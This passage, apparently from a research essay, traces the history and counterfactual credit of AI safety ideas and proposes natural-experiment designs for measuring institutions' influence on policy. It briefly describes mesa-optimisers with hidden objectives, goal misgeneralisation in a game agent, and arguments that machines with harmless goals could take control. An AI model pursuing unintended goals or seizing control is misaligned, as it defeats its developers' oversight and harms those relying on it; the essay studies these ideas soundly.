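Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and Bostrom named it in 2012, citing him. Bostrom had already published an example similar to Minsky's in 2003, about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. Minsky and Bostrom may have come up with their examples independently, but the examples only illustrate the general claim, which came later from people who knew each other's work. Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, who had been writing about related dangers for years, in his paper, and had worked in the 1980s at a computer company that Minsky advised.

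The history of learning from human preferences is better documented. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, which is difficult when nobody can write down exactly what counts as good. Preference-based methods have people compare samples of behaviour and train a second model to predict their choices. That model then supplies the reward. In 2011 a French group that included Riad Akrour and a German group that included Johannes Fürnkranz presented such methods at the same European conference. The French group compared whole runs of behaviour, while the German group compared single actions. Of the four histories, this one comes closest to independent simultaneous discovery, although the two groups belonged to the same research community.

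In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's later work. Akrour's group had used small problems with hand-coded features, while Christiano's group used neural networks on video games and robots with many joints. The 2017 paper therefore built on Akrour's work, and Christiano's group should get credit for making the method work at a useful scale.

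A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. One of them, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI, where people had discussed the same danger under the name "optimization daemons" by 2016. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Their work cites the 2019 paper, so it also grew out of earlier AI safety work.

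Researchers outside AI safety found parts of this idea. In 2016 researchers at DeepMind trained a network that learned a learning procedure, which they regarded as an achievement. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues described "shortcut learning", in which image classifiers rely on clues such as the background. Neither group described the part that worries safety researchers, which is a capable system pursuing an aim its makers hadn't intended.

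Scaling laws are findings about AI progress more than safety ideas, but the case for compute thresholds relies on them. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues, at the California laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, reported that error falls predictably as training data grows, across translation, speech, images and text. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar patterns for language models and extended them to training compute. They cited the Baidu paper, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. While there, he and several of Hestness's later co-authors wrote a paper on speech recognition that reported a steady fall in error as training data grew.

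### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

ChatGPT's success after its release in November 2022 made people in AI safety ask whether the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had helped start a race. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought that others would certainly have developed the technique eventually, once it mattered commercially, and that doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. He guessed that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten, and that he had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

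Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited human feedback with most of its success. Christiano answered that a free and convenient chat page mattered more, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well. He also complained that if everyone assigned credit so generously, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained.

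Christiano later corrected that last argument. When causes are independent, the variances of their effects add up, so the typical sizes of those effects can sum to more than the typical total. If AI investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, as many as 100 separate causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A claim that seems to give one cause too much credit can therefore be consistent with many others like it.

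Habryka also turned out to be counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, making $10 billion only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano found that reasonable. He estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka put the delay nearer eight to sixteen weeks. Their estimates still differed by a factor of four or more, but both were in weeks, and the effect of human feedback alone would be smaller on either view.

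They also disagreed about who would have done the work otherwise. Christiano named John Schulman, whose OpenAI team he thought had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him it was harmful. A team at another company with no ties to Christiano would be better evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which gave some users hostile replies in early 2023, had reportedly been trained without RLHF, and Habryka thought it might show how poor the alternatives were. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

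One critic argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect work has in most of science and engineering. That seems right, but the benefit of each year gained matters too. He conceded that most of the follow-up work on human feedback hadn't worked well with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected it to start working with models about 100 times smaller than it needed. So for part of the time his work gained, people could make little use of it.

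### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs as examples, and asked LessWrong readers for more.

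One reply in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* quoted Einstein's opinion that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", and proposed general relativity instead. Another pointed out that the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had connected dirty hands with deaths in maternity wards before Pasteur. Such disputes are hard to settle, because possible rivals who read about a discovery stop trying to make it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek is a better case because he kept his method of making lenses secret, and other makers took decades to match his microscopes.

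One reader also suggested an example from AI safety, logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reader reviewed the earlier work and judged that nobody else had been close. If so, the paper may have brought the idea forward by many years. But sometimes nobody else is working on an idea because few people want it. Another reader said of John Conway's surreal numbers that inventions of this kind often lead to few further discoveries, in which case each year gained would bring little benefit.

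Some leads also depend on an employer. In the 1940s Barbara McClintock found that certain genes in maize change position, and most geneticists dismissed the idea for decades. According to one reply, she could continue her work because the Carnegie Institution had given her a permanent post that didn't depend on her colleagues' approval. On this view, a historian who credits her with a lead of 20 years or more should also credit the institution.

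### Replacing an author or a whole field

Researchers who studied with the same people or read the same forum are only weakly independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if one researcher had dropped an AI safety idea, a colleague on the same forum would have had an 80 per cent chance of publishing it within five years. If the forum, the funders and the jobs had never existed, the chance that anyone published it might have been 20 per cent. Rediscovery by the colleague shows that the first researcher was replaceable, so more of the credit belongs to the institutions around them both. Only rediscovery by an outsider suggests that the idea would have appeared without the field. Most of the later work in the four histories came from people with ties to the earlier work, so it is better evidence about whether individual authors were replaceable than about whether the ideas needed the field.

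Hindsight also merges different ideas under one name. Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Anyone can defend it by describing a singleton as a multiple whose other discoverers gave up when they heard the news. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) suggests looking at individual theorems, and AI safety ideas need similarly specific comparisons. Turing's prediction and Omohundro's argument both concern machines that take control, but a government that had read only Turing would not have known that a harmless goal could lead a machine to do so. Even an exact match can mislead when the idea is simple, as when two groups settle on the same round number.

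Two groups may discover the same idea, but only one may get it adopted, because of who they are. The Baidu team published two years before OpenAI, but OpenAI used its own results to justify spending far more on larger models. If only Baidu had published, the evidence would still have existed, but it might not have reached Ben Buchanan in Washington, and he might have read it differently coming from a Chinese company. Losing one of two publications could therefore delay policy by much longer than the time between them.

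Turing's lecture, the 2011 work on preference learning and Baidu's paper each developed much of an idea without the AI safety field's institutions. None had much effect on policy or company practice until people with more money or better connections took the idea up. This suggests that ideas alone are seldom enough, but the technology was changing too. Nobody could have built Turing's thinking machine in 1951, and the neural networks of 2011 were too weak for preference learning to produce a useful chatbot. To separate the effect of who promoted an idea from the effect of the technology, a researcher would need to compare two teams that reached the same idea at about the same time, only one of which was well placed to promote it.

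## Natural experiments that separate people from institutions

In a natural experiment, an event the researcher didn't arrange changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. If a think tank's leading advocate for a new rule dies in a car crash, the result is a mixed case, in which the person is gone but the idea (his proposal) and the institution (his colleagues and their funding) remain. Economists have also found natural experiments in biology, where many pairs of teams have reached the same idea at about the same time.

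The reason for the change matters too. Suppose the advocate instead quits because he can see that the proposal is losing. When it fails, an observer may blame his absence for a defeat that would have happened anyway. This problem is common, because people take jobs, leave them and win grants partly according to how their work is going. A crash is unrelated to the proposal's prospects, but it is only one case. Economists therefore look for events that affected many people or organisations, and compare those affected with similar ones that were not. They often subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, a method called difference-in-differences.

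### One discovery, two employers

Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, asked whether inventors pay as much attention to a discovery from a university as to the same discovery from a company. Bikard used "paper twins", papers in which separate teams report essentially the same discovery, because universities and companies choose different projects and comparing all their papers wouldn't answer the question. In one pair, Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University each traced obesity in diabetic mice to the same mutation. When a San Diego company patented a treatment for obesity and other diseases, it cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

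Bikard looked for twins by using software to search the references of 42,106 articles in leading journals for pairs of papers that scientists usually cited together, and always side by side when they did. The search found 39 sets of twins with at least one academic and one company paper. Inventors had cited papers from these sets in 479 patents, citing the company papers 74 per cent of the time and the academic ones 62 per cent. Comparing twins within the same patent, Bikard estimated that an inventor was 23 per cent less likely to cite the academic paper.

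The estimate depends on how alike the twin papers are. They came out 2.2 months apart on average, and journals published 24 of the 39 sets back to back. Young scientists who read anonymous copies found the academic papers more detailed, but saw no significant difference in clarity or practical emphasis. Bikard still found the gap after allowing for such differences in style.

The design holds the idea nearly constant, but different scientists wrote each twin, so the people vary along with the institution. The scientists' earlier papers and patents didn't predict which twin inventors cited, which is some reason to credit the employer. But one inventor told Bikard that citing a single twin was "like checking the box", and that people might have seen the other twin even if it wasn't cited.

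### Dismissed scholars and bombed buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, and it did the same in Austria after annexing it in 1938. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used both events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of values is.) Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05, a quarter as much. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals lasted. Losing leading scientists did the most harm.

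The dismissals affected some universities more than others. Göttingen and Berlin, which had some of the world's best departments, lost many scholars. Comparing each department with its own past helps account for this, but a top department might have declined anyway as the centre of world science moved to the United States. The bombing also came years after the dismissals, when Germany was already at war.

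Buildings are only a small part of an institution, so Waldinger's result does not by itself show that people matter more than institutions, though it is sometimes summed up that way. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) connects the recovery to how easily universities can replace basic equipment and laboratory space. The posts, the budgets and the university's name survived the bombs. For a think tank such as CSET, the equivalent would be an office fire, which would probably do much less harm than losing its main grant.

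Universities could hire successors, so the lasting loss measures only the difference in value between the dismissed scientists and their replacements, as with Sophie the charity worker. The difference was large here, perhaps because so many of the best candidates had to leave the country at once.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, software used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to it in subject. The study compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 built the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

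After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than the comparison group would predict, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the two changes together imply

0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ 5.4

That is close to the 5.2 per cent rise that Azoulay and colleagues estimated for the whole subfield, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. A researcher who looked only at the total could have concluded that the star hardly mattered.

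The number of new papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Many of the authors came from other fields, and they drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to block outsiders, who seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer outsiders entered where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, so institutions affected how much the star's absence changed the field.

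About half of the stars died after a long illness, which gave them time to prepare a successor. Sudden deaths are a cleaner test, and the main results held for both groups, though the estimates were less precise. A harder problem is that a life sciences laboratory is often built around its head, so a death may close the laboratory too. In those cases, the design can't separate the effect of losing the person from the effect of losing a small institution.

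For AI safety, the most useful lesson is that removing someone can change which ideas succeed, as well as how many. Suppose a prominent advocate of compute thresholds had discouraged outsiders from proposing other ways to choose which models to regulate. Without him, the government might have adopted a different rule rather than none. Researchers who counted only the laws he supported would miss this.

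### Inventors who change firms

Deaths and dismissals are rare, but people change jobs all the time. Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues (2020), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, used 37 years of American patents to compare how much inventors and their employers explain. Studies of this kind often use a two-way fixed-effects model, which the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis developed in the 1990s to study wages:

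yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψ_J(i,t) + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the output of inventor *i* in year *t*, often on a logarithmic scale. The inventor's own contribution, αᵢ, stays the same across jobs. J(i,t) is the firm where the inventor works that year, and ψ is the fixed amount that firm adds to each employee's output. βxᵢₜ accounts for things that change over time, such as experience, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains.

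Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines produces 4 patents a year at a firm called North and 6 after she moves to South. Tom has always worked at South and produces 9. Ines's move implies that South adds 2 patents a year more than North does, and Tom produces 3 more than Ines at the same firm. If Ines had never moved, we would see only 4 patents at North and 9 at South, and we could not divide the difference of 5 between the firms and the inventors. Moves therefore supply the mixed cases, and they also help us compare people who never move with others, as long as someone who has moved works at the same firm.

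The model assumes that a firm adds the same amount for everyone, so it predicts that Tom would earn 7 patents a year at North. But if Tom's work depends on South's equipment, he might earn only 4 at North. Working at South rather than North would then add 5 patents a year for Tom and 2 for Ines, so the person and firm effects would interact and the model's assumption would be false. A researcher could still fit the model, but ψ would be an average that was wrong for both of them.

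NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* describes data on over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. From these data, Cabral and colleagues estimated that inventors' own abilities were 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produced more than others.

That ratio describes variation, so it depends on which cases are in the sample, as Lewontin warned about genes. Listed companies can generally pay for laboratories and patent lawyers, and the sample left out inventors with no employer, who might have produced far less.

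People also choose their moves. Cabral and colleagues found that talented inventors tended to join firms that had weak capabilities of their own but employed other talented inventors. *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated* (Guccione and Roldan-Blanco, 2026) found more productive inventors at firms that faced strong competition. The model can handle lasting preferences like these because α and ψ already include lasting differences between people and between firms. It goes wrong when people move because their output is about to change. If Ines leaves North just as her best project runs out of ideas, the model will attribute the decline to South.

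Colleagues are also hard to classify. If Ines does better at South because Tom helps her, the model's estimate of the firm's effect includes his help. An analyst comparing AI companies would likewise have to decide whether to count a strong safety team as people or as part of the institution.

### Four designs for AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses any of these designs to measure AI safety's influence on policy. The table gives versions that look possible, with rough guesses at the sample.

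| Event | Comparison | Outcome to measure | Likely sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company closes a safety team, and its members go elsewhere | The same researchers before and after, against researchers whose teams survived | Safety papers, and tests published before a model's release | Tens of researchers at about five companies |
| A new president replaces political appointees | Offices that lost appointees working on AI, against offices where career staff did similar work | Rules, agreements and tests still in use a year later | Perhaps a dozen offices |
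| A fellowship accepts applicants above a cut-off | Applicants just above it, against those just below | Policy jobs, and bills or rules they worked on, after five years | About 100 people over several years |
| A company and an outside team publish the same result | The two papers | Citations and borrowed passages in government documents | A handful of pairs |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, in May 2024. The closure is a better test than an ordinary job change because junior members of the team probably didn't choose it. It is a poor test for the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, because they had already resigned. Leike then joined Anthropic, so a researcher could compare his work at the two companies. But companies have different publishing rules, and someone who moves to a more secretive employer will look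 less productive even if they do more. With only about five companies, it would also be hard to tell whether a company's money, leadership or publishing rules made the difference.

The close election made the January 2025 change of administration hard to predict, which is useful in a natural experiment, but the change affected every channel of influence at once. The executive order, the officials behind it and the US AI Safety Institute's old purpose were all gone within months. Comparing offices within the government would help, since they all faced the same new president, but the new administration chose which offices to cut and also pushed out many career officials. An official's sudden illness would be a cleaner event. Collin Burns's resignation wouldn't qualify, because his tie to Anthropic may have caused it.

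Fellowships offer the best chance to compare similar people who did and didn't get an institution's help. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and has 20 places. The applicants ranked 18th and 23rd are probably much alike, so a later difference between people just above and just below the cutoff is mostly due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It needs an actual ranking, which a programme may not have if each host or mentor chooses their own fellows, and the programme would have to share its records. Some applicants who just miss the cutoff will find another fellowship, and for them the comparison measures the benefit of this programme over the next-best option.

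Small numbers are a serious problem even here. Suppose a researcher follows 50 people just above the line and 50 just below, and 60 per cent of the first group have policy jobs five years later, against 40 per cent of the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.098

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points, so the programme might have made almost no difference or doubled people's chances. Halving the width of that interval would take 400 people, more than a small fellowship could supply in many years. Even then, the estimate would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, who may gain more or less from a place than the strongest applicants.

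AI safety also has some candidates for paper twins. In autumn 2023, a small group of researchers outside the big companies and a team at Anthropic published separate work within a month of each other on using sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. If officials mostly cited Anthropic's version, that would suggest the company's name or contacts helped the idea spread. The two teams weren't fully independent, though, and Anthropic's paper was longer and more elaborate. A researcher would need many such pairs, and would have to check for differences in quality, as Bikard did.

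### From an average to a particular law

Jobs and offices may matter more in policy than the patent figures suggest, because an official needs a post before drafting a rule and usually needs other people to approve it. A scientist can publish a paper without a minister's consent, and patents name their inventors. Small changes are also harder to detect in policy than in science, because papers are numerous while a government may pass only one important AI law in several years.

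The 8.6 per cent rise after a star's death is an average across thousands of subfields, so it doesn't show what happened in any one of them. Suppose researchers found that losing an expert inside government lowered a proposal's chance of adoption by an average of 20 percentage points. Someone studying the 2022 chip rule could use that as a first estimate of Saif Khan's effect, then adjust it for what was unusual about the case. They could raise the estimate because the rule was technically difficult, and lower it because there were other CSET scholars in the White House.
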